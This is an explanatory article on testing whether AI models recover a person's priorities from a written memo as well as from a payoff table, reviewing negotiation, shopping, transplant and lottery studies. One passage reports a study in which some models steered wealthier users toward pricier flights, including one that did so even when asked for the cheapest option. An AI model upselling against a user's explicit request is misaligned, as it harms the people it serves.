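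Small errors in the weights can cause only a small regret. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that if the absolute errors in a set of weights sum to ε, the regret is at most 2ε. In the top row, the weights sum to 1 and the errors sum to 0.4, so the bound is 0.8, or 80 points. The actual regret was 20 points, so the bound is most useful when the errors are tiny.

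Match rate counts every pair equally. The guess of 60, 25 and 15 fails to rank C above A, but the firm would lose only 2.5 points by taking A instead of C. If a model wrongly chose A over B, the firm would lose 20 points, and both errors would lower match rate equally.

Regret also needs a scale, because some decisions have more at stake than others. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* divides regret by the difference between the best and worst options available. By that measure, choosing A loses 100% of what was at stake. Drossman and colleagues instead divided the utility of the chosen option by the highest utility possible, which would give A a score of 0.71 even though A is the worst lease on the list. In their experiment, the schedule that the assistant proposed before hearing any preferences already scored 0.56 on average. They also reported how often the assistant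 found the best possible schedule, which is easier to interpret.

### Splitting up the regret

Suppose a tester runs a large number of lease decisions and gets these invented results:

| Reader | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Model with the table | 3 |
| Ideal reader with the memo | 8 |
| Model with the memo | 20 |

The table-memo gap is 17 points, but the model isn't responsible for all of it. Eight points are missing from the memo, either because prose is a poor way to convey them or because the manager forgot to include them. The model also loses 3 points when it has the exact numbers and nothing to interpret, which suggests that it sometimes decides badly. The remainder is a rough estimate of the cost of misreading:

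20 − 8 − 3 = 9

The parts need not add up exactly, because regret changes only when the chosen option changes. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic error that takes 10 points off A's score. With the payoff table, this does no harm because A was already last. But if the model has read the memo and guessed weights of 70, 20 and 10, the same error lowers A from 70 to 60. The model then picks C instead, which offsets part of the misreading by reducing regret from 20 points to 17.5.

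The model might also decide less carefully with a memo than with a table. Working out the weights takes effort, and a model that is unsure of them may default to the cheapest lease. In that case, it loses more than 3 points to bad decisions and less than 9 to misreading. The ideal reader's 8 points are also uncertain unless the memos come from a template.

To get parts that do add up, the tester can have the model state the weights after reading the memo, then use a program to find the best lease under those weights. If the program's choices have a mean regret of 16, misreading accounts for the 8 points above the ideal reader's regret. The model's own choices add another 4, for a total of 20. This breakdown makes sense only if the model uses its stated weights when it decides. The tester can also reveal the true weights after the model has read the memo and check whether its choice improves.

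### What negotiation games have tested

Negotiation games already have the exact utility functions that a paired test needs, but their designers have usually given models the payoffs as numbers. In one of Davidson and colleagues' games, models represent a landlord and a tenant. Rent runs from $500 to $1,500, and each extra $100 gives the landlord one more point and the tenant one fewer. Every three months added to the lease gives both sides a point. Each model sees its own payoff table but not the other side's.

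These models did have to infer preferences from conversation, but only their opponent's. Before making an offer, a model predicted what the other side would accept, and the researchers checked whether the offer was consistent with the prediction. They also suspected that models might find the same payoffs harder to handle in a different story. They tried corporate mergers and loan agreements but didn't compare them systematically.

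Abdelnabi and colleagues used a larger format called a *scoreable game*, adapted from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss a project, such as an airport, and must settle five issues, which allow 720 different deals. Each party has secret scores that add up to at most 100 and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. About 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

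The models received their scores and minimums in the prompt, along with an explanation of how the scores related to their goals. The researchers measured how often the models decided badly with the table by counting "wrong deals", in which a model proposed something below its own minimum. With the best instructions they found for each model, GPT-4 did this 1.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 did it 19%. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 would favour strong environmental protection regardless of its role, and found that it followed its assigned payoffs.

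Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' replication comes a little closer to testing the effect of wording. Two of its games have identical scores but describe the project differently. GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 55% of runs with either description. With the rewritten description, Mistral-Small's rate fell from 80% to 60%, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 85% to 95%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so Mistral-Small's drop amounts to four runs and could be chance. Both descriptions also came with the scores, so the models never had to infer their own priorities from the text.

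The replication found other problems that a paired test could share. A ranking of models can depend on the scenario. In a third game, Mistral-Small never reached a passing deal, while Qwen2.5-72B reached one 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's success rate also varied between 5% and 65% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. Tuning the instructions on one model and then using them for all would give that model an advantage.

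A simple program also did surprisingly well. For each party in turn, it changed randomly chosen issues in the current proposal, one at a time, until the proposal met that party's minimum score. In the original game, this produced a deal acceptable to all six parties 47% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. A player that has the scores can therefore succeed in these games without much understanding of what anybody wants.

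Later tests have continued to express preferences as numbers. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of people negotiating with an AI agent, instructs the agent to use its payoff matrix to maximize its total score. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted their scenarios from business school courses and gave each side a private utility function. In their human baseline for a job negotiation, 23 pairs of trained students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved 75%.

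High scores in these games are good evidence that a model can apply a utility function and bargain with it, but they don't show whether it could have worked out the function from a paragraph by the person it represents. A tester could adapt the scoreable games to check this, since each party already has written goals. The tester would replace the scores and minimums in one party's prompt with a memo, and keep the numbers for marking. The tester would then judge how well the model had understood the memo by the true score of each deal that the party proposes. Whether the group reaches a deal would be a poor measure, because that also depends on the other five players.

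## How models score with numbers and with prose

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the paired test in full, so the size of the gap between tables and memos is unknown. Pan and colleagues' negotiation games come closest. Other experiments change something besides the format, or compare a vague request with a clear one, but they can still show what might cause a gap.

### Games with and without payoffs

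Two experiments tested whether models could turn a description of a game into a payoff table. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, used 110 descriptions of five simple games, each with two players and two actions. Half the descriptions gave payoffs as numbers and half used only words. GPT-4o had to write each game as a short program containing a payoff table, and it got 88% right. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), GPT-4o scored 77% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.5%.

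Comparing the two halves of the set would not measure the table-memo gap, because the halves had different passing criteria. In the follow-up, the model's table had to match the correct payoffs exactly when those were known. Otherwise, it only had to satisfy the rules of the game, which mostly concern the order of the outcomes.

Getting the order of the payoffs right may not be enough to make a decision. In the game Stag Hunt, a player does best when both players cooperate and worst when cooperating alone. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3, defecting against a cooperator 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. It makes sense to cooperate if the other player is more than 50% likely to do the same. If mutual cooperation is worth 10 instead, the order is unchanged but the threshold drops to about 11%. A model could pass with either set of payoffs. GPT-4o had also written most of the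 descriptions, so it was often translating its own prose.

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared stories with numbers on a much larger scale. They turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a simple game, and had 15 models play against copies of themselves. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The minister says "my best outcome" is to accelerate while the rival holds back, and "by far my worst case" is to hold back while the rival accelerates. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both hold back than if both accelerate.

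The researchers ran the stories alone and then with the payoffs added as numbers. They measured how often the two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, and how often they reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing only its action. Averaged over 14 models, adding numbers made Nash equilibria 7.7 percentage points more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a game of brinkmanship, and made the outcome with the highest total 10.6 points less common. The overall welfare score varied by only about 1.6 points across repeated runs of the original stories, so random variation probably doesn't explain the change.

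In a third version, the researchers removed the stories from the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs. Models then chose the Nash equilibrium 91% of the time. With the stories, both copies had cooperated in 47% of cases, so they reached the equilibrium in at most 53%.

Models choose to accelerate far more often when given numbers, which always gives the minister a higher payoff. This doesn't show that they understand the payoffs better with numbers, because the story already ranks all four outcomes, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking is enough to identify the action with the higher payoff. A model that chose to limit the weapons may have understood the payoffs perfectly and given weight to the dangers of an arms race. The numbers may also have made the scenario look more like a textbook exercise. Cobben and colleagues set out to measure harm to both sides, and their scores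 can't distinguish a model that misread its principal's interests from one that understood them but declined to pursue them at everyone's expense.

The scale of the numbers in a payoff table can also affect a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs on ten different scales. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative. In the lease example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 mean the same as 50, 30 and 20, but a model might choose differently with each set. If a tester uses only one scale, the gap between the table and memo results could therefore be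 partly due to that scale.

The order of the options can matter too. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination games, both players had to pick the same option without communicating, and they succeeded about 85% of the time when the payoffs were explicit. Shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If a model always favoured the first lease listed, its score would rise or fall by the same amount with a table as with a memo, so a paired test should shuffle the leases in both.

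### Vague and specific requests

Shopping experiments are closer to what people ask of an assistant, but they vary the wording of the request and never supply a payoff table. In a working paper they revised in October 2026, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose coffee in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. According to Market Business News, the models were sometimes told to find the lowest price per weight and sometimes given a vaguer goal. They had to request each piece of product information separately, and in some sessions each request cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often they chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

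| Goal | Free information | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The vague wording lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points when information was free and by 54 when it was costly. Models often stopped before asking for the package weight or the cents in the price, so they couldn't work out the unit price even if they knew how. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, but models could still skip the weight when Wadi and Ma put the price in one field.

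Some of those choices may have been reasonable. Few bags of coffee are cheap enough to save a shopper $10, so an assistant that stopped looking could have served someone with a vague goal quite well. This still counts as a failure in the experiment, where the lowest unit price is the right answer in all four conditions. The 54-point difference therefore combines losses from requests that left the answer open with losses from the model misreading them.

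The experiment also shows a loss that a paired test could easily miss, because a test that lists every fact about leases A, B and C doesn't show what a model does when it has to look for those facts. If finding out means emailing each landlord, a model told that "a break clause would help" may not send the emails.

In another study from 2026, *Et Tu, Brute?*, researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University asked 13 models to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for 32 fictional people. Eight models picked more expensive options for wealthier people who had made the same request, as Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* reports. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* gives the average difference in fare between rich and poor travellers for three of the models:

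| Model | Open request | Request for the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |

With an open request, recommending a more expensive flight to a richer traveller could be a sensible use of a prior, since people with more money will often pay more to avoid a layover. But a request for the cheapest flight has one right answer whatever the traveller earns, and an ideal reader would have no regret. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mostly followed the request, but Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy travellers and $128 to poorer ones. The cheapest of the 200 flights cost $91, according to *I ty, Brutusie?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

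A numerical limit, such as "under $200", worked for most models where a plain word had failed, although Gemini still had trouble with it. But a price cap is a threshold, which a model can check one flight at a time without making any trade-offs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same model would do better with a table of weights than with a memo.

### Written explanations and fitted weights

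*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to comparing a utility function with prose. The researchers asked 26 people how a transplant system should balance six aims, such as the years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. For each question, people saw the results of two imaginary systems and chose the better one or said they were too close to call. They could also explain their answers in writing.

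A program used each person's answers to about 40 questions to narrow down their weights in an additive utility function, much as the $400 sentence shrank the triangle of possible weights for the firm. Everyone then answered ten more questions, which served as a test.

Thirteen of the 26 people had written explanations. The researchers gave three language models these people's earlier answers and explanations and asked the models to predict the test answers. In a second version, the models also received the fitted weights. In a third, the program used the weights alone when one option was clearly ahead, and otherwise used the second version's prediction.

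| Information used | gpt-5.4-mini | Mistral 7B | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus fitted weights | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Weights for clear cases, model for close ones | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The fitted weights alone predicted 82.3% of the answers, better than any of these. That is 107 of 130 answers, ten from each of 13 people. The best result involving a language model was 103, and a lead of four answers could easily be chance. The weights beat gpt-6-luna working without them by 12 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance but still comes from very few people. In the full group of 26, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points from person to person, so an average over 13 people could be off by five points or more.

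The second row of the table resembles a test in which the payoffs are given, because the models had each person's weights. They could have scored 82.3% by applying those weights. All three did worse, so departing from the weights lost them more correct answers than it gained. They may have trusted the explanations too much or made arithmetic mistakes. If they made arithmetic mistakes, part of what looks like a failure to infer people's preferences is a failure to apply them correctly.

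These results don't isolate the effect of prose, because no version gave a model the explanations without the choices. The explanations also justified individual answers, whereas a memo describes someone's priorities as a whole. The researchers could measure only match rate, not regret, and many misses may have mattered little. Across all 26 people, the fitted weights matched 75.8% of test answers, or 91.2% allowing for a small margin of error in utility. Overall, the results are consistent with Ellis and Huang's finding that past choices predicted later ones better than written instructions did.

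### Why an order is easier to recover than weights

Models have done much better at working out the order of someone's priorities. *GENEGO*, an undated paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, describes a negotiating agent that infers its partner's priorities from their conversation. The agent got the exact order right on 82% of turns and the top priority right on 97%. A random guess would get the order right one time in six with three issues and one time in 120 with five.

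The agent compares the issues two at a time, judging which one matters more to its partner, and combines the results with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The agent gives each issue a strength, choosing the strengths that best fit all its comparisons, and orders the issues by strength. It estimates its confidence in the order by repeating the calculation on random samples of the comparisons. Its orders were right 14% of the time when its confidence was low and 94% of the time when it was high. An assistant with a similar measure of confidence could use it to decide when to ask its principal a question.

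An order is easier to get right partly because very different weights can produce the same order, as with the firm's memo, so an estimate of the weights can be far off and still give the right order. Comparing issues in pairs can also reveal mistakes. Five issues make ten pairs, and a wrong answer on one pair will often contradict the answers on the other nine.

People also tend to talk in comparisons. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to sort negotiation remarks into a few standard forms, such as "this issue is important" or "this option is preferable to that one". These forms give some information about the order of a person's priorities, but not about how much more one matters than another.

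A system that needs numbers has to get the distances between priorities from somewhere else. *MIND* (2026), a system for planning group travel, prompts the model to rate priorities from 1 to 10 by how strongly people express them. "Must" and "essential" get 9 or 10, while "prefer" and "nice to have" get between 1 and 4. A "must" could count for anything from 2.25 to 10 times as much as a "nice to have". The designers chose this scale, and it would barely separate the priorities of a traveller who says "must" about everything.

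Bradley–Terry strengths can't supply the missing distances either, since they reflect how consistently one issue beats another. If rent beats delay in every comparison, rent gets a far greater strength whether the firm's weights on the two are 50 and 30 or 80 and 15.

The materials for a negotiation study from October 2026, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), contain a good example of what a ranking leaves out. They describe one party's priorities in prose and also give its scores. The prose names a top priority on environmental and noise controls, which is worth clearly more than any other option, and a second priority on workforce transition. It names a favourite on each of three other issues but adds that none is worth a war. The scores are as follows:

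| Issue | Favourite option | Next best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and noise controls | 44 | 27 | 0 |
| Workforce transition | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| Each of the other three | 10 | 8 or 10 | 0 or 1 |

Suppose this party must choose between two deals, both with its favourite options on the three minor issues. The first deal gives it its favourite option on environmental controls and its worst on workforce transition. The second gives it its next-best option on environmental controls and its favourite on workforce transition. A reader with only the prose would probably take the first deal, because it gives the party its favourite option on the issue it cares about most. But the first deal is worth 75 points and the second 83. The prose omits the party's good fallback on that issue, so a reader could rank the issues correctly and still lose 8 points.

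*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) argues that knowing someone's priorities is also different from acting on them well. Some of its negotiators receive a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The *GENEGO* agent earned 22.0 points per negotiation, against 19.1 for a strong prompt-only baseline. But it also kept a record of every offer and followed a strict rule about concessions, so the extra points may not have come from understanding its partner better.

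### Newer models

Only a few of these results can be used to compare generations of models. In the transplant study, gpt-6-luna got 11 more of the 130 answers right than gpt-5.4-mini when both worked without the fitted weights. But Mistral 7B, a small open model, also beat gpt-5.4-mini, by eight answers. The study had 13 participants, too few to establish a trend.

In Cobben and colleagues' games, some newer models were more sensitive to numbers than the older GPT-4o. Adding payoffs to the stories lowered the GPT-5 family's rate of reaching the best joint outcome by 15 to 30 points, while the rates for GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet barely changed and Grok 4.1 Fast's rose. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how well its choices served both sides.

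Zhu and colleagues have better evidence that stronger models need less help inferring preferences. In February 2026 they gave their negotiating agents software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Weaker models improved a great deal and frontier models only modestly. The frontier models may already have been making most of these inferences unaided, although the software's planning could account for some of the difference.

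ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests the most recent models on multi-step personal tasks in an environment of emails, calendars, receipts and chats. The tasks resemble everyday delegation, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well models recover a utility function. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but over three identical runs it succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks.

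In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. A payoff table would have listed the pickup as a requirement or as an attribute with a very large weight. Without a table, the agent has to find the relevant message and recognize that it limits what the person can do that afternoon. The failure rate alone doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

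## How much of the loss comes from the person writing

When a model chooses badly after reading a person's memo, the memo may be the cause. A tester can check by having someone else write a memo about the same preferences, while keeping the model and the options the same. If the model does better with the new memo, the original left out something that prose could have conveyed. If no writer helps, the model may be bad at using memos, or the person's choices may be hard to predict from any source. Even a well-written memo leaves some things open, so the test compares the original with a better memo, not a perfect one.

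### The same reader with a different writer

Ellis and Huang made this comparison in their lottery experiment, with 267 American adults in early 2026. People first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt for their AI agent, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write well. Afterward, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

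| Source of the prediction | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, knowing nothing about the person | 65% |
| Claude with the person's own prompt | 71% |
| Claude with a prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with the 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point gap between prompts and choices is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. It looks larger next to the gains over the 65% that Claude could predict without any information, since prompts added six points and choices added nine. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompts, but two easy ones, in which one lottery was plainly better, brought Claude only to 68%.

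The AI-written prompts are the best evidence that the writers were responsible for the gap. One copy of Claude was given a person's 13 choices and the same instructions as the person, and wrote a description of their preferences. Another copy read only that description and predicted the new choices. It did significantly better than with people's own prompts, and about as well as with the choices. Claude's descriptions and people's prompts were both in prose and were read by the same model, so neither the format nor the model can explain why people's prompts did worse.

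Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's prompts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's. An instruction to take the highest chance of winning gives no guidance for cases where the likelier prize is much smaller. An instruction about expected value at least covers those cases, because expected value multiplies each prize by its probability.

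An AI-written prompt might also suit an AI reader for reasons other than clarity, such as familiar phrasing. Ellis and Huang's replication with GPT-5.4 is some evidence against this. The main results were similar, but GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices from Claude's prompts and only 71% from its own. If models understood their own phrasing best, GPT-5.4 should have predicted more choices from its own prompts. But no people made predictions from the prompts, so long descriptions full of technical terms may still suit language models in general. People whose prompts resembled Claude's tended to have a smaller gap between the two agents, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation.

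The experiment could also understate how much people lose by writing badly. Claude could describe only what the 13 choices revealed, whereas a person might know how they would treat a lottery they had never seen. But Claude got 29% of the new choices wrong when it used people's own prompts, and better writing reduced that by only two percentage points. Some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable because people choose inconsistently. None of the new pairs exactly repeated an old one, so we can't tell from the results how often people would have contradicted themselves.

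Lotteries are also unusually simple to describe, because they consist of prizes and probabilities, and the participants saw summary figures such as the average payment. A manager choosing an office has more attributes to remember, which could make the writing worse. But the manager can state a requirement, such as step-free access, that a few past choices might never reveal.

### Who writes well, and who knows it

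Individual results varied widely around the average. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller for people who were patient or comfortable with AI.

The loss was larger for people whose choices departed from *expected utility*, the rule that a lottery is worth the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The economist Maurice Allais described such departures in 1953. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Both expected utilities have fallen to a quarter, so the person should still prefer the $30 option. Many people instead switch to the $40 option, a pattern called the *common ratio effect*.

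The *common consequence effect* is a change in preference caused by changing an outcome that both options share. Suppose a person chooses between a certain $30 and a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include a 75% chance of $30. If that part is replaced with nothing, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility, the person should prefer the same option in both cases, but some people switch.

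Each participant could show up to four of these effects, and three-quarters showed at least one. Each additional effect lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points with the prompt and 2.6 points with the choices. Among people who showed none, the two match rates did not differ significantly. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more effects have more complicated preferences, which their choices reflect but their prompts do not. Inconsistent choices could account for part of the pattern, because the researchers counted switches in either direction and someone choosing at random would show two effects on average. But random choices would also make the choice data less useful, so inconsistency doesn't easily explain why the match rate fell more with the prompts.

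People could not reliably tell which agent would serve them better. When they had to pick one, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were often wrong. A manager may therefore be confident in a memo that is a poor guide to what the manager would choose.

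Some models are also more likely than others to act on a poor prompt. When the prompt and the past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude agents given both followed the prompt 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 agents 49%.

### The same goal with different instructions

Writers who all want the same thing can also produce very different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more of that money. They could simulate negotiations as many times as they liked before submitting.

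The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated for themselves, even though differences in taste should not have mattered. The wording of the prompts, summarized as a list of numbers, explained about 63% of the variation. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Switching to better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals *machine fluency* and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

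These writers had to supply a bargaining strategy as well as a goal, so some of the variation reflects negotiating skill rather than how well people describe their preferences. A paired test of tables and memos should therefore keep strategy out of the memo. If one manager writes "open with a low offer" and another doesn't, their agents could get different rents even if both agents understood their managers' priorities perfectly.

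### How well people know their own weights

People can describe their weights accurately only if they know them. Psychologists have studied this for decades by fitting weights to people's choices and comparing them with the weights people say they used. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes well-known experiments by Nisbett and Wilson from 1977, in which participants couldn't accurately report what had influenced even simple decisions, such as which socks to buy.

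Cash and Oppenheimer found that people also have limited insight into their more consequential decisions. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test results. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. Parents of teenagers did no better than other people.

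Fitting weights to 14 choices is imprecise, so even people with perfect insight would not show a correlation of 1 between their stated and fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose strictly by their stated weights, and got correlations of about 0.79 in most of the studies. That benchmark may be a little too high, because the simulated people never made a careless choice. Still, using the stated weights instead of the fitted ones would have changed between 16% and 21% of the choices. A model that applied the stated weights flawlessly would differ from the fitted weights' predictions just as often.

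Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar problem in a small study of office email. Fifty people compared pairs of emails and said which they would rather have an AI draft. On average they ranked urgency as the most important factor, just ahead of the effort of writing the email (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18). But urgency had almost no relationship with their choices, and effort mattered most. Weights based on what people said predicted 57.7% of choices, against 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. People also overstated urgency in hindsight, mentioning it in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time and in 66% of their comments afterwards. A memo written from memory could have the same bias.

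*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most substantial challenge to this pessimism. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes each, then reported how they had chosen. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

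Participants also estimated their own weights better than other people did. The other people saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that participants weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. Individual accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it.

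Several differences in method help explain why these results look so much better than earlier ones. Earlier studies often assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40% of the people in Morris and colleagues' studies did. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those people excluded, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

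The correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, so participants could score well partly by knowing what matters to most people. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and checked whether the people who gave it more weight also reported giving it more weight. A reader trying to tell one firm from another needs the kind of knowledge Cash and Oppenheimer tested.

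A mismatch can come from the fitted weights as well as from the person. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how much the measure can matter. They used data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy, were to them in AI responses, and then rated responses from 21 models. People who prioritized a quality did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a text-based measure of it, but they did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. A researcher with only the text-based measure might have wrongly concluded that people didn't know what they wanted.

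Chen and colleagues found that concrete requests were more informative than general priorities. Length counted for less in the ratings of people whose written feedback, including feedback on previous conversations, had asked for brevity, and for more in the ratings of people who had wanted longer replies. People's general priorities did not predict how much length mattered to them. A reader may therefore learn more about a manager's view of delay from a complaint about a six-month wait than from a statement that "flexibility matters".

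Even the more favourable results come from conditions that few memo writers have. Morris and colleagues presented the attributes in a table, told people in advance to notice how they were choosing, and asked for the weights straight after 100 choices. A manager writing about an office has usually made few such choices, has to remember the attributes, and is predicting a decision.

### Preferences that form while people answer

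Some writers may have no settled weights to report. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, researchers showed 32 British family doctors descriptions of their own and their colleagues' prescribing policies. The doctors recognized the policies they had stated themselves no better than those researchers had derived statistically from their prescribing. We would expect this if the doctors had worked out their stated policies only when asked, but the two kinds of description may also have been equally recognizable.

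In a 1995 review, Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often build their preferences in the course of answering, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets:

- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
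- The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet set a higher price for the riskier one. These *preference reversals* suggest that people focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when setting a price. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, but they reproduced it even with better controls and real incentives.

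Reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic attributes the difference to people giving the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they work out what would make them equal.

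If people give different rankings when asked the same question in a different way, no single utility function can represent all their answers. But later experiments eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A company that leases offices every month may therefore have much firmer trade-offs than one that moves every ten years. Even a first-time tenant would rather pay less rent for the same office, but may not have a definite answer to how much more rent a break clause is worth.

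A memo can therefore be honest and well written even if its writer has no fixed utility function. Suppose the manager's choices between leases imply weights of 70 on rent, 20 on delay and 10 on the break clause, but the manager's stated trade-offs imply 50, 30 and 20. Under the first set of weights, lease A is best and a model that picks B has a regret of 8.3 points. Under the second, B is best and a model that picks A has a regret of 20 points. Unless there is a reason to treat one set as the true weights, the tester can't say which model inferred the manager's preferences more accurately.

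Assigned payoffs avoid this problem. With people's own preferences, a tester could elicit the weights in more than one way and report the regret under each. If the same lease ranks first every time, the inconsistency doesn't matter for that decision. If the top lease changes, some of the apparent loss comes from treating an unsettled preference as if it had a right answer.

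## Checking whether the model's answers fit one utility function

A tester who doesn't know the principal's true utility function can't calculate regret, but can still check whether the model's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for questions whose answers nobody can verify. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, if a firm has settled preferences but no single utility function fits all of the model's judgements about the firm, at least one of those judgements must be wrong.

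### Two ways to ask about the same preference

Ford and colleagues built an audit of this kind for judgements in dollars. It starts with a short description of someone's priorities, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", which stays fixed throughout. The model then answers two types of question, each in a new conversation so that it can't see its earlier answers:

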